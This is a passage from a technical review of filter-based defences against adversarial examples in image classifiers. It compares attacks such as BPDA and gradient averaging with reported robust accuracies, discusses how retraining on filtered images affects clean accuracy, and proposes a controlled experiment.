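- A single-step attack does better than one with many steps.
- An attack without gradients does better than one with full access.
- Random guessing finds adversarial images that the gradient attack missed.
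- A larger budget does not raise the success rate, or an unlimited budget does not bring it to 100%.

All of these compare an attack with another that should be weaker. They mean that a defence's reported robust accuracy is unreliable, though they don't prove that the defence fails. Borji's edge-only model, for instance, was about as accurate on photographs attacked at 32/255 as at 8/255.

Randomness causes a different problem, because the gradient changes with every draw. The attacker can average it over many draws, as Stalder and colleagues did:

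$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_t\big[L(t(x), y)\big] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_x L(t_i(x), y),$$

where each $t_i$ is an independent draw of the random transform. Suppose that the true gradient at one pixel is 1 and that individual draws scatter around it with a standard deviation of 5. If the scatter is Gaussian, a single draw has the right sign only 58% of the time. The average of 100 draws has a standard deviation of 0.5 and the right sign about 98% of the time. Randomness has made the attack 100 times slower and left it almost as accurate.

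Athalye and colleagues used these two methods against Guo and colleagues' five input transformations: cropping and rescaling, reduced bit depth, JPEG compression, total variation minimisation and image quilting. They first reproduced the original result on Inception v3, where the strongest transformations kept accuracy above 60% for perturbations of 1% of the image's L2 norm. Their attack then reduced accuracy to 0% at the same relative size and made the network output a randomly chosen wrong class every time. These two results can be compared more directly than the two papers' main figures because they use the same network and the same measure of perturbation size.

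Two other transforms in Athalye and colleagues' study did little better. Random resizing and padding had kept 32.8% accuracy under its developers' strongest attack, but accuracy fell to 0% under the study's attack. PixelDefend, which uses a generative model to replace the image with a more probable one nearby, fell from a claimed 46% to 9%. Diffusion purification works on the same principle, so PixelDefend's failure is a reason to be cautious about purifiers whose developers tested them only against attackers unaware of the defence. Defense-GAN, which rebuilds handwritten digits with a GAN, kept 55% accuracy. Athalye and colleagues attribute this better result to imperfections in how it searches for the nearest generated image, and calculate that an ideal version would have 0% accuracy.

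### Evaluations that tried and still failed

By 2020, nearly all new defence papers included an attack that took the defence into account. Tramèr and colleagues found that many of these attacks were badly matched to the defence, often because researchers had reused an attack that had worked against a different one. The attacks Tramèr and colleagues designed were usually simpler. Against a preprocessing defence, they mainly needed to include the preprocessing in the loss that the attack optimises.

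ME-Net illustrates the difficulty. It randomly deletes many of an image's pixels, estimates the missing ones, and passes the result to a classifier trained on images rebuilt in this way. Its developers tested it with BPDA and restarted the attack several times, but they used only one random draw at each step. Tramèr and colleagues averaged over 40 draws at each step.

| CIFAR-10 accuracy at 8/255 (%) | BPDA, one draw per step | BPDA, average of 40 draws |
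|---|---|---|
| ME-Net | 35 | 15 |
| ME-Net with adversarial training | 50 | 32 |

The ResNet-18 in the second row exceeds 40% with adversarial training alone, so adding the transform seems to have reduced its robustness. This is probably because the attack used during training could not find the worst perturbations, so the network never learned to resist them. Athalye and colleagues saw the same effect with thermometer encoding, where adversarial training gave about 50% alone but 30% with the encoding.

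When Tramèr and colleagues removed ME-Net's preprocessing and attacked only its classifier, they could not get accuracy below 10%. An ordinary classifier would fall to about zero. Training on damaged and rebuilt images therefore seems to have made the classifier somewhat more robust, even though the transform contributed little at test time.

Another defence, Mixup Inference, blends the incoming image with several random ones and averages the classifier's outputs. On a network that already had 42.5% robust accuracy, it appeared to raise this to 63.4% against an attacker unaware of the defence and to roughly 57% against an adaptive attack designed by its developers. Tramèr and colleagues included the blending in their own attack and measured 43.9% robust accuracy, so the defence had added almost nothing. They consider similar results from aware and unaware attacks a warning sign, because knowing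 the defence should help the attacker considerably.

Tramèr and colleagues claim only that the evaluations failed to show that the ideas behind these defences have merit, not that the ideas have none. Likewise, a filter may give a small real benefit even if its evaluation was flawed, as ME-Net's training apparently did.

### Do real attackers know the transform?

Defenders can fairly reply that these tests assume an unusually well-informed attacker. Many attackers may use ready-made software and know nothing about any filter in front of the classifier. Even one who knows about the filter might have to submit more trial images or make a change that people would notice.

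Some evidence supports these defences. The boundary attack needs no gradients and uses only whether each trial image fools the classifier. It starts from a heavily altered picture and moves it step by step towards the original. In *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*, the ordinary version of this attack made no progress against JPEG compression or a reduction to eight brightness levels, even after 30,000 trials.

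The low-frequency version got past both transforms without any information about them. After 30,000 trials, its mean squared error was about 0.001, which corresponds to a typical pixel change of 8/255. On an unprotected classifier, it reached the same error in fewer than 3,000 trials on average. A successful attack therefore needed perhaps ten times as many trials against the transforms, which helps a service that charges for each request or blocks users who send thousands of similar pictures. In the paper's example from Google Cloud Vision, a commercial image-labelling service, about 1,000 trials changed the top label on a picture of a dog from "dog breed" to "close-up".

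Athalye and colleagues think that a credible threat model should at least assume that the attacker knows the network's architecture and training algorithm and can submit trial images. They also reject computing time as a measure of robustness, since a defence is no safer if attacking it takes ten seconds instead of one. That argument is convincing when the attacker works on a private copy, but weaker when every trial image must go through the defender's system, which can count and limit submissions.

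The argument about visibility is also partly right. Sharma and colleagues found that low-frequency perturbations with an L-infinity size of 16/255 were noticeable, while unrestricted perturbations of the same size were not. Forcing attackers towards low frequencies could therefore expose them if a person looks at the picture. But many automated systems classify images that nobody checks, and the Carlini-Wagner results above show that much smaller low-frequency perturbations can succeed against a classifier with no other defence.

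Records of attacks on deployed systems, showing how often attackers adapt to a filter, would strengthen the evidence for the defenders' position. Accuracy under a fixed attack that doesn't account for the filter doesn't measure this, or how much harder or more visible the filter makes attacks. To measure difficulty, researchers could find the smallest perturbation, or the fewest trials, that defeats the same classifier with and without the filter, using an attack suited to each. To measure visibility, they could ask people to pick out attacked images from both cases, with the attacks' success rates held equal.

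### The gap to adversarial training

AutoAttack is still the usual measure for comparing defences. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) describes it as widely considered the most reliable benchmark. *RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, is the largest public collection of results, and its newest listed entries date from 2024.

RobustBench excludes defences that generally have zero gradients, use randomness at test time or run an optimisation loop, because these features often make attacks harder without adding much robustness. The rules exclude Canny edge maps and random noise, but a linear Fourier, derivative or Wiener filter would qualify and would need no special test.

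The next table sets transforms against adversarial training on CIFAR-10, with an L-infinity budget of about 8/255.

| Defence | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (RobustBench) | 94.78 | 0.00 | AutoAttack |
| Best adversarially trained network (RobustBench) | 93.68 | 73.71 | AutoAttack |
| Small adversarially trained network (RobustBench) | 87.35 | 58.50 | AutoAttack |
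| Learned and Canny edges (Sun and colleagues) | 79.21 | 33.08 | PGD with BPDA |
| Noise, then bilateral filter (Stalder and colleagues) | 67.9 | 18.9 | Averaged over the noise |
| ME-Net (Tramèr and colleagues) | – | 15 | BPDA, averaged over 40 draws |
| Detector and low-pass filter (*DAD*) | 93.05 | 37.37 | AutoAttack, unaware of the defence |

The best transform tested against an attacker who knew about it is about 40 points behind the best adversarially trained network. Network size accounts for some of the gap, but even a small adversarially trained network from the ResNet-18 family leads by 25 points. The comparison also favours the transforms, because the attacks used to test them were either narrower than AutoAttack or did not account for the defence.

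On ImageNet at 4/255, the best network listed by Croce and colleagues has 59.68% robust accuracy and 78.62% clean accuracy. Sun and colleagues' edge classifier had 22.73% accuracy under PGD. *VanillaBench* (2026) reports up to 64% accuracy for robust ImageNet networks under AutoAttack, but its ordinary reference network is 93.58% accurate on clean images. That is very high for 1,000 classes, so the test may have used an easier set of images.

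No comparable figure exists for the Fourier and Wiener filters in the earlier sections. Shaham and colleagues designed attacks using knowledge of the defence, but these took only one step. Kapoor and colleagues tested segmentation, and Wu and colleagues' 53.15% came from pictures that the classifier probably already labelled correctly. Borji attacked a learned edge detector using knowledge of the defence and reduced accuracy to 0.3%.

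A transform may still make an adversarially trained network more robust, as Stalder and colleagues' noise and filter appeared to do. The results for ME-Net and thermometer encoding are a reason to test that combination with independent attacks.

The protection from adversarial training also depends on the kind of perturbation. Sharma and colleagues found that the adversarially trained ImageNet network from the 2017 competition was roughly as vulnerable to low-frequency perturbations as an undefended one. They did not find this weakness in Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network. The ImageNet result may not hold for current networks, because the perturbation budget of 16/255 was four times the one RobustBench uses for ImageNet, and the network tested is much older than those at the top of RobustBench's list.

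## Retraining on transformed images and clean accuracy

No fixed transform can raise the accuracy of the best possible classifier on clean or attacked images. Real networks are less accurate than this ideal classifier, so a transform can still help or hurt them by changing what they learn. To measure this effect, researchers would train the same architecture on the same data with the same effort, with and without the transform, and compare clean and robust accuracy. Most published experiments change something besides the transform.

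### A limit on the best accuracy

Let $g$ be a deterministic transform and $h$ any classifier of transformed images. The defended system $h(g(x))$ takes an ordinary image and returns a label, so it is itself a classifier of ordinary images. The best defended system therefore cannot be more accurate than the best classifier overall:

$$\max_h P\big[h(g(x)) = y\big] \;\le\; \max_f P\big[f(x) = y\big].$$

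The argument also covers robust accuracy, which requires a classifier to be correct on $x + r$ for every $r$ within the budget, rather than just on $x$. The defended system is still one of the classifiers on the right-hand side.

If $g$ has an inverse, the two sides are equal. Take the best classifier $f$ and let $h$ apply the inverse of $g$ and then $f$. Then $h(g(x)) = f(x)$ for every image $x$.

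A transform $g$ that cannot be undone gives some different images the same output, and $h$ must then give them the same label. This lowers the best possible accuracy only when the merged images have different most probable classes. Suppose two images are equally common, and the first shows a cat with probability 0.9 and the second a dog with probability 0.8. The best classifier is right 85% of the time. If $g$ makes the images identical, the merged image shows a cat with probability 0.55, and no classifier can be right more than 55% of the time. If the second image instead shows a cat with probability 0.8, "cat" is the best label for both, and the best possible accuracy stays at 85% after merging.

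The limit applies to the best possible function, but a particular kind of network, trained on limited data for a limited time, can do better on transformed images than on the originals.

### Which transforms can be undone

As noted earlier, adding up signed first differences recovers a row of pixels if the first one is known:

$$x[n] = x[0] + \sum_{m=1}^{n} d[m].$$

The row (0.2, 0.5, 0.4, 0.9) has differences 0.3, −0.1 and 0.5, and adding them in turn to 0.2 restores the row. With both horizontal and vertical differences, one known pixel per colour channel is enough to reconstruct the whole image, because every other pixel can be calculated from it by following the differences from neighbour to neighbour. Without that pixel, the network loses only the overall level of each channel.

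Differences between 8-bit pixels run from −255 to 255, so they do not fit in an ordinary 8-bit image. The stored values must keep their signs and full range, because clipping them or taking absolute values destroys information.

A pair of signed Sobel images loses slightly more. Both Sobel filters remove the constant term and every wave that alternates from pixel to pixel horizontally or vertically, as follows from the gains given earlier. On a 224 × 224 image, these terms make up 448 of the 50,176 coefficients, or about 0.9%.

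Dividing each Fourier coefficient by its gain undoes a Wiener filter with fixed gains. This works if no gain is zero, but it magnifies rounding errors, by a factor of 100 where the gain is 0.01. This hardly matters inside a network that calculates with about seven significant digits, but it can ruin an image saved with 8 bits per value. The local adaptive Wiener filter can't always be undone, because it replaces a pixel with the local average wherever the local variance is below the assumed noise. With a window three pixels wide, for example, it erases faint stripes that repeat every three pixels.

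A Gaussian mask has no zero gains either, but at six times its width $s$ the gain is about $10^{-8}$, too small for ordinary network arithmetic to preserve. A sharp low-pass mask removes some frequencies completely. An edge map loses the most information, because a 32 × 32 binary map holds at most 1,024 bits, while a colour photograph of that size takes up 24,576 bits.

### What training does with an invertible filter

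If a network can undo the filter, retraining can teach it the same function it would have learned without one, leaving it vulnerable to the same adversarial images. The network cannot fully undo a filter that destroys detail, but some of the lost detail may have helped to identify the object.

Part of the inverse is easy to learn. A first-layer unit that computes $x[n+1] - x[n-1]$ from pixels can compute the same value from differences as $d[n+1] + d[n]$. This works for any unit whose weights along each row sum to zero, which includes most edge detectors. Units that measure brightness are harder to reproduce because they need a running sum over a long row, and a 3 × 3 kernel covers only three pixels of that row.

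Even when the inverse exists, training may not find it. Take a linear classifier with weights $u$ on the filtered image $Ax$. Its score is $u \cdot Ax = w \cdot x$, where $w = A^{\mathsf{T}}u$ are the weights that it effectively gives to the original pixels. A gradient step of size $\eta$ on $u$ changes these weights by

$$\Delta w = -\eta\, A^{\mathsf{T}}A\, \nabla_w L.$$

For a convolution with gain $H[k]$, the factor $A^{\mathsf{T}}A$ multiplies the step at frequency $k$ by $|H[k]|^2$. If a Wiener filter has a gain of 0.1 at some frequency, the classifier learns to use that frequency 100 times more slowly than without the filter. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, also limits use of that frequency, because relying on it as much as before requires weights ten times as large, which multiplies the penalty by 100.

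An invertible filter can therefore behave like a lossy one if training stops early or penalises large weights. This calculation is exact only for a linear classifier, and a deep network has more ways to compensate, but the result suggests that Wiener and derivative filters have opposite effects on training. A Wiener filter with low gains at high frequencies makes the network less likely to rely on fine detail. The first difference has a squared gain of 4 for the finest stripes and about 0.01 for a wave 63 pixels long, so it makes the network more likely to use fine detail first.

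*GaborNet* (2019) shows how changing the first layer can affect the speed of learning. It restricts the first layer of AlexNet, an early convolutional network, to Gabor filters. These respond to stripes of a particular width and direction within a small area, and training adjusts their parameters. After five passes through ImageNet, test accuracy was 29.15% with the Gabor layer and 36.65% without it. Between passes 10 and 30, the Gabor network moved ahead by almost two points, and by the end the two were nearly equal. Stopping the comparison after five passes would therefore have shown a 7.5-point loss that later disappeared.

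### When the lost detail is the fragile part

Losing detail may help the defender. *Order-Regularized Fourier Features for Spectral Bias and Adversarial Robustness* (Westerbeek, 2026) cites an argument by Ilyas and colleagues (2019) that adversarial examples can arise from features that predict the class well but are brittle. If those features lie mostly in fine detail, a low-pass filter would make the classifier less vulnerable while also removing information that helps it predict the class.

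Suppose a coarse feature identifies the class 90% of the time and is too strong for the attacker to change. A fine feature identifies it 99% of the time, but a small perturbation can reverse it. A network that relies on the fine feature has 99% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. If a filter deletes the fine feature, both figures become 90%. Neither result breaks the limit, because an unfiltered network could also reach 90% on both by ignoring the fine feature. With the filter, ordinary training reaches a solution that would otherwise require adversarial training.

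Some evidence supports this account. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness in the Spatial Frequency Domain* (Liao, Yeh and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments by Wang and colleagues (2020) in which smoothing a network's convolution kernels often made it more robust but substantially reduced its accuracy. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2023) finds that adversarial training makes networks more robust by making them focus more on low frequencies.

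Researchers disagree about whether networks should ignore fine detail. *Mitigating Low-Frequency Bias* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2024) calls the neglect of high frequencies a critical limitation of adversarially trained networks. If this is right, some of the lost detail is useful and can be defended against attack, and a filter that permanently removes it loses accuracy that better training could have kept.

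### Retraining on lossy transforms

Retraining recovers much of the clean accuracy that a lossy transform removes, but usually not all of it. Guo and colleagues trained a separate ResNet-50 for each transform on ImageNet, where the ordinary network has about 76% clean accuracy. The retrained networks had 65.41% with cropping, 66.29% with total variation minimisation and 69.66% with quilting.

Quilting lost the least clean accuracy, even though it replaces every patch of the picture with one from another photograph. Total variation minimisation lost more, although it starts from about half of the original pixels. The amount of original image that survives is therefore a poor guide to the loss of clean accuracy, as the cat and dog example would suggest. The loss depends on whether the classes can still be told apart in the transformed images.

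Some of the loss in clean accuracy may come from the randomness in these transforms. When Guo and colleagues combined the prediction for a quilted image with predictions for ten random total-variation reconstructions, clean accuracy rose to 72.38%, from 70.07% for quilting alone. The combination uses two retrained networks and eleven predictions, so it can't be compared equally with one ordinary ResNet-50. The gain in robustness was also less secure than it looked, given Athalye and colleagues' later attack.

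Zhang and Gao report in *Countering Adversarial Examples* that clean accuracy rose from 65.4% to 66.5%. They modified JPEG compression to remove more of the frequencies where perturbations are strong relative to the picture. They then fine-tuned copies of a ResNet on images compressed at different qualities, with Gaussian noise added, and averaged the outputs of four of these copies and the original network. Ordinary JPEG without retraining lowered clean accuracy to 60.5%.

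The extra point probably comes from averaging five networks. A proper control would average five networks fine-tuned for just as long on uncompressed images. In a separate comparison of training methods, Zhang and Gao's noisy training gave between 63.0% and 65.1% clean accuracy.

In the same comparison, doubling the training on noisy, compressed images from 14 to 28 passes lowered clean accuracy from 65.10% to 63.10%, and raised accuracy under PGD at the smaller of two attack budgets from 40.01% to 42.17%. Networks also adapted to the compression quality they trained on, and the one fine-tuned at quality 50 did badly on uncompressed images.

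Zhang and Gao's defence-aware test is less convincing. Under BPDA, the five networks together kept 60% accuracy on Inception v4, while ordinary JPEG kept 1%. They argue that no single smooth function can approximate five different compression steps, but an attacker can approximate each step separately and add the five gradients.

Ziyadinov and Tereshonok (2023), in *Low-Pass Image Filtering to Achieve Adversarial Robustness*, used a true low-pass filter, a Gaussian blur. They trained the network on both sharp and blurred images, rather than on blurred images alone, and blurred every image at test time. They report that clean accuracy decreases "just slightly".

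Ziyadinov and Tereshonok measure the benefit as the error rate without the filter divided by the error rate with it. This ratio was at least 1.4 and averaged 8.8. The average is weighted heavily towards easy datasets, where the error rate can approach zero. A fall from 50% to 2% gives a ratio of 25, while a fall from 90% to 45% gives only 2. They attacked the images with FGSM before blurring them with the filter, and chose the blur that gave the highest accuracy on attacked images.

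Retraining did not always help in their experiments. On photographs of hands playing rock-paper-scissors, the network trained with blurred images performed well for perturbations below 3% of the pixel range, or about 8/255. For stronger perturbations, the filter helped this network less than it helped one trained only on sharp images. Training on blurred images may make a network more sensitive to any coarse part of a perturbation that passes through the filter, but the experiment does not test this.

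Westerbeek's thesis uses the simplest classifier, logistic regression, which separates the effect of the input from the effect of a deep network. The Fourier versions of the classifier take as input the magnitudes of an image's discrete Fourier transform, without the phases. In the ordered version, training starts with the lowest frequencies and adds higher ones over 20 passes through the data.

| Clean accuracy (%) | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
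|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 92.81 | 39.25 |
| Fourier magnitudes | 84.04 | 35.51 |
| Fourier magnitudes, low frequencies first | 83.26 | 42.19 |
| Small convolutional network on pixels | 98.92 | 69.12 |

Discarding phase can make images of different classes indistinguishable. Rotating an image by 180 degrees leaves its Fourier magnitudes unchanged, apart from possible effects at the border, so the classifier cannot distinguish a 6 from the 9 made by rotating it. This may explain part of the nine-point drop in accuracy on MNIST.

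On CIFAR-10, the ordered version beat the pixel classifier by three points even though its input contained less information. This can happen because a weighted sum of magnitudes can separate some classes that a weighted sum of pixels cannot. The ordered version also beat ordinary training on magnitudes by almost seven points, perhaps partly because its final mask leaves out the highest diagonal frequencies, about a fifth of the coefficients. The rest would come from the path training took. Each figure comes from a single run, so small differences are weak evidence.

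Westerbeek found no clear gain in robustness, but attacked the Fourier classifiers by changing the magnitudes directly. A change of 0.05 to a magnitude is not the same as a change of 0.05 to a pixel, so these results cannot be compared with those of the pixel classifiers.

### Transforms built into the first layer

Liao and colleagues divided each image into 8 × 8 blocks, computed the DCT of each block and passed all 192 resulting channels to the rest of the network. The DCT is exactly invertible and preserves the L2 norm, so neither lost information nor unequal gains can explain a change in accuracy.

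Adding the DCT layer to four architectures, each tested on three datasets, changed clean accuracy by between −2.8 and +1.6 points, with an average loss of about 0.3. Under PGD with 100 steps at a budget of 0.01, or about 2.6/255, the networks with the layer were more accurate in all twelve comparisons, by 13 points on average. For ResNet-18 on ImageNette, an easy ten-class subset of ImageNet, accuracy under attack rose from 14.4% to 31.4%.

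The DCT layer also replaced the first few layers of each network and reduced the image's width and height eightfold in a single step, and either change could affect robustness. A trainable convolution with 8 × 8 kernels could have learned the same weights as the DCT, so the useful comparison is between networks that differ only in whether those weights are fixed. Liao and colleagues compared the DCT with a trainable layer of the same kernel size and attributed much of the robustness to the first layer's weights, especially those for low frequencies. If they are right, fixing the weights helps because training would not have found them, which supports the objection that a network need not undo an invertible transform.

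Their baselines were weak, however. The ordinary networks had only 78–80% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, where more than 90% is common. A transform that doesn't lower the accuracy of a 78% network might still lower that of a 95% network by several points, because the more accurate network has to use finer distinctions.

*First Line of Defense* (Suresh, Nayak and Kalyani, 2025) went further and redesigned the first layer as a noise filter. It enlarged the layer's kernels from 3 × 3 to 15 × 15, increased their number to 256, and added a step that replaces each value with the largest in its 5 × 5 neighbourhood. Training sets the kernel weights, so the filter is not a fixed transform. The table gives clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack with perturbations of up to 1/255, an eighth of the usual limit.

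| Network and dataset | Clean, ordinary (%) | Clean, new layer (%) | Attacked, ordinary (%) | Attacked, new layer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 91.26 | 83.09 | 12.41 | 55.14 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 92.42 | 80.44 | 43.83 | 60.42 |
| EfficientNet-B0, CIFAR-10 | 92.29 | 87.14 | 42.24 | 62.27 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-100 | 65.34 | 54.86 | 1.01 | 21.58 |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 77.90 | 62.22 | 10.88 | 41.09 |
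| ResNet-50, Tiny ImageNet | 69.70 | 60.98 | 24.08 | 28.08 |

Every network lost 5 to 16 points of clean accuracy and gained robust accuracy at this small attack budget. On CIFAR-10, EfficientNet gained 20 points under attack and lost 5 on clean images, while on Tiny ImageNet the gain was only 4 points and the loss was 9. Suresh and colleagues also found that the layer weakens high frequencies, so the results fit the idea that fine detail helps classification but is easy to attack.

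The robust accuracy figures may be somewhat high. For four of the six networks with the new layer, single-step FGSM lowered accuracy more than 40-step PGD did, which Athalye and colleagues list as a warning sign of hidden gradients. But the differences were only 0.4 to 1.3 points, and AutoAttack includes an attack that doesn't use gradients, so hidden gradients probably don't account for most of the gain.

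Suresh and colleagues also claim an advantage over adversarial training, but the adversarially trained ResNet-20 in their comparison had only 36.47% robust accuracy at a perturbation budget of 1/255. The small adversarially trained network in RobustBench has 58.50% at 8/255.

Other work trains networks on derivative-like inputs for reasons unrelated to attacks. *Deep Clustering for Unsupervised Learning of Visual Features* (2018) trains AlexNet without labels, by grouping similar pictures and learning to predict the groups. Most first-layer filters captured only colour when the network was trained on colour photographs, but became edge detectors when it was trained on Sobel images. *Unsupervised Pre-Training of Image Features on Non-Curated Data* (2019) uses a similar method and describes Sobel filtering as crucial to good performance. Without the filtering, a network can meet its training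 objective by grouping pictures by colour, which teaches it little about objects. Sobel filtering prevents this by removing the colour, though a classifier trained with labels has less need of it.

*Effects of Gabor Filters on Classification Performance of CNNs* (2026) suggests that applying Gabor filters to images before training helps shallow networks more than deep ones. For one set of photographs, the filters made no significant difference to ResNet-18's accuracy, but the features that best separated the classes appeared at an earlier layer. The fixed filters seem to replace some of the processing that a deeper network would otherwise learn. A shallow network is therefore a poor test of whether filtering reduces clean accuracy.

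### Filtering with adversarial training

Adversarial training already steers networks away from fragile detail, so a filter has less left to add. Bu, Huang and Cui, in *Towards Building More Robust Models with Frequency Bias*, placed filters between the stages of adversarially trained networks. Each filter splits the feature maps $z$ into a smooth part $\hat z$, made by a Gaussian low-pass filter, and the remainder, and then recombines them:

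$$\alpha \hat z + (1-\alpha)(z - \hat z).$$

If the low-pass filter's gain at some frequency is $H$, the total gain is $(1-\alpha) + (2\alpha - 1)H$. The network learns a separate $\alpha$ between 0.5 and 1 for each channel. For any fixed $\alpha$ strictly between these limits, no gain is zero, so the filter can be undone. In a trained network, the average $\alpha$ rose from 0.69 in the first stage to 0.77 in the last, so the gain at the lowest frequencies was about 2.2 to 3.3 times the gain at the highest.

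For comparison, Bu and colleagues trained the same networks without the filters, under the same settings. On CIFAR-10, the filters raised ResNet-18's accuracy under AutoAttack from 47.42% to 49.26% but lowered its clean accuracy from 85.13% to 82.90%. In a larger network, WRN-34-10, they raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 51.43% to 51.87% and clean accuracy from 85.32% to 85.97%. The filters' effect on clean accuracy may therefore depend on the size of the network.

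They also trained ResNet-18 with different filter cut-offs, keeping each cut-off fixed throughout training. This is close to the comparison needed for input filters, except that these filters acted on features rather than on the input images.

| Cut-off factor | Clean accuracy (%) | PGD, 20 steps (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 82.56 | 52.34 | 49.08 |
| 0.25 | 81.15 | 55.12 | 49.66 |
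| 0.125 | 80.32 | 55.34 | 50.13 |

Stronger smoothing lowered clean accuracy by 2.2 points and raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 1.1 points. It raised accuracy under PGD by 3.0 points, so testing only with PGD would have made the trade-off look favourable.

Another of their experiments suggests an even smaller effect. With $\alpha$ fixed at 0.5, the formula gives $0.5z$, which halves every frequency equally and so filters nothing. That network had 81.86% clean accuracy and 53.91% under PGD. With $\alpha$ fixed at 1, only the smooth part passes, and the accuracies were 82.27% and 54.16%. Complete low-pass filtering raised both by less than half a percentage point.

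Bu and colleagues argue that filtering features is better than filtering the input, because an input filter permanently removes detail. As evidence, they compare their method with frequency regularisation, which applies a low-pass filter to the input during adversarial training and adds a penalty on differences between clean and attacked outputs. On WRN-34-10, frequency regularisation had 80.59% clean accuracy and 52.06% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 85.15% and 55.18% for their method.

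But their method in that comparison also used adversarial weight perturbation, which disturbs the network's weights during training. Without any filter, that technique reached 85.57% on clean images and 53.90% on attacked ones. It accounts for most of the advantage over frequency regularisation on attacked images and all of it on clean ones. The 4.7-point gap in clean accuracy between frequency regularisation and plain adversarial training is better evidence that filtering the input lowers clean accuracy, although the added penalty may also contribute to the gap.

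Adversarial Spectrum Defense, the method in *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition*, filters each picture before passing it to an existing adversarially trained detector, which is not retrained. It protects person detectors against patterns printed on patches or clothes. The filter uses wavelets to measure the strength of detail at several scales, averages it over small neighbourhoods, and blurs every region where the result exceeds a threshold.

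Blurring targets strong adversarial patterns, and the detector's training protects it against weak ones. Against attacks adapted to the defence, the paper reports an improvement of 21.73% in average precision, a standard detection score, over earlier methods. However, the detector learned from unblurred images, so this result does not measure the effect of retraining. The paper also notes that ordinary clothes with bold patterns can have frequencies similar to adversarial ones, and blurring them could reduce accuracy on clean images. A detector trained on blurred images might recover some of that loss.

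### The missing experiment

None of these studies trained a classifier on Wiener-filtered images or on signed differences of each colour channel. Kapoor and colleagues measured a loss of half a point on clean street scenes, and Shaham and colleagues measured a ten-point loss with a low-pass mask, but neither network had been trained on filtered images. Borji did retrain, but on edge maps. The closest evidence on how such retraining affects clean accuracy comes from Yin and colleagues, whose network was trained on images passed through a sharp low-pass filter and lost about four points on CIFAR-10.

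An experiment that answers the question would train one convolutional network and one vision transformer, each from random weights, on these inputs:

| Input | Can be undone? | What the comparison isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Original pixels | – | Baseline |
| Signed differences of each colour channel, plus one pixel | Yes | Faster learning of fine detail |
| Wiener filter with no gain below 0.1 | Yes | Slower learning of weak frequencies |
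| The same filter with its lowest gains set to zero | No | Loss of those frequencies |
| Wiener filter followed by its exact inverse | Already undone | Rounding and programming errors |

The two Wiener filters differ only at frequencies where the first has a gain of 0.1, so any difference in their results comes from deleting those frequencies instead of weakening them. Signed differences need six channels for a colour image, plus a way to supply the known pixel. The other inputs should repeat their channels to make six, so that every network's first layer is the same size.

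The networks should all be trained on the same pictures and random crops, with the crops made before the transform. Each type of input needs its own learning rate, chosen with the same number of trials on separate validation images, because a rate that suits pixels may be wrong for differences between pixels. *GaborNet*'s early deficit is a reason to compare the networks at several training lengths. With 10,000 test images and 95% accuracy, the standard error from the choice of test images alone is about 0.2 percentage points, so detecting a half-point difference requires several training runs and a paired comparison on the same images.

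Attacks should change the original pixels and use the exact gradient through the filter and network together. The accuracy of ordinary networks falls to about zero at a perturbation of 8/255, so the tests should start well below 1/255 and record the smallest perturbation that causes an error. Repeating the whole experiment with adversarial training would show whether adding a filter improves on adversarial training alone.

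Researchers could also check directly whether a network has undone its filter. If it has, the gradient of its loss with respect to the original pixels should have nearly the same frequency spectrum as the baseline's. They could also start with the trained baseline, put the filter and its inverse in front, and continue training with the inverse free to change. If the network stays as accurate and as vulnerable to adversarial images as before, the baseline's solution is stable under training with the filter. A network trained from random weights might still settle on a different solution.

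The best result for the defender would be higher robust accuracy with no loss of clean accuracy. If clean accuracy falls, the filtered network should be compared with an unfiltered one that has the same clean accuracy, such as one adversarially trained with a small perturbation budget, because adversarial training can also raise robustness while lowering clean accuracy.
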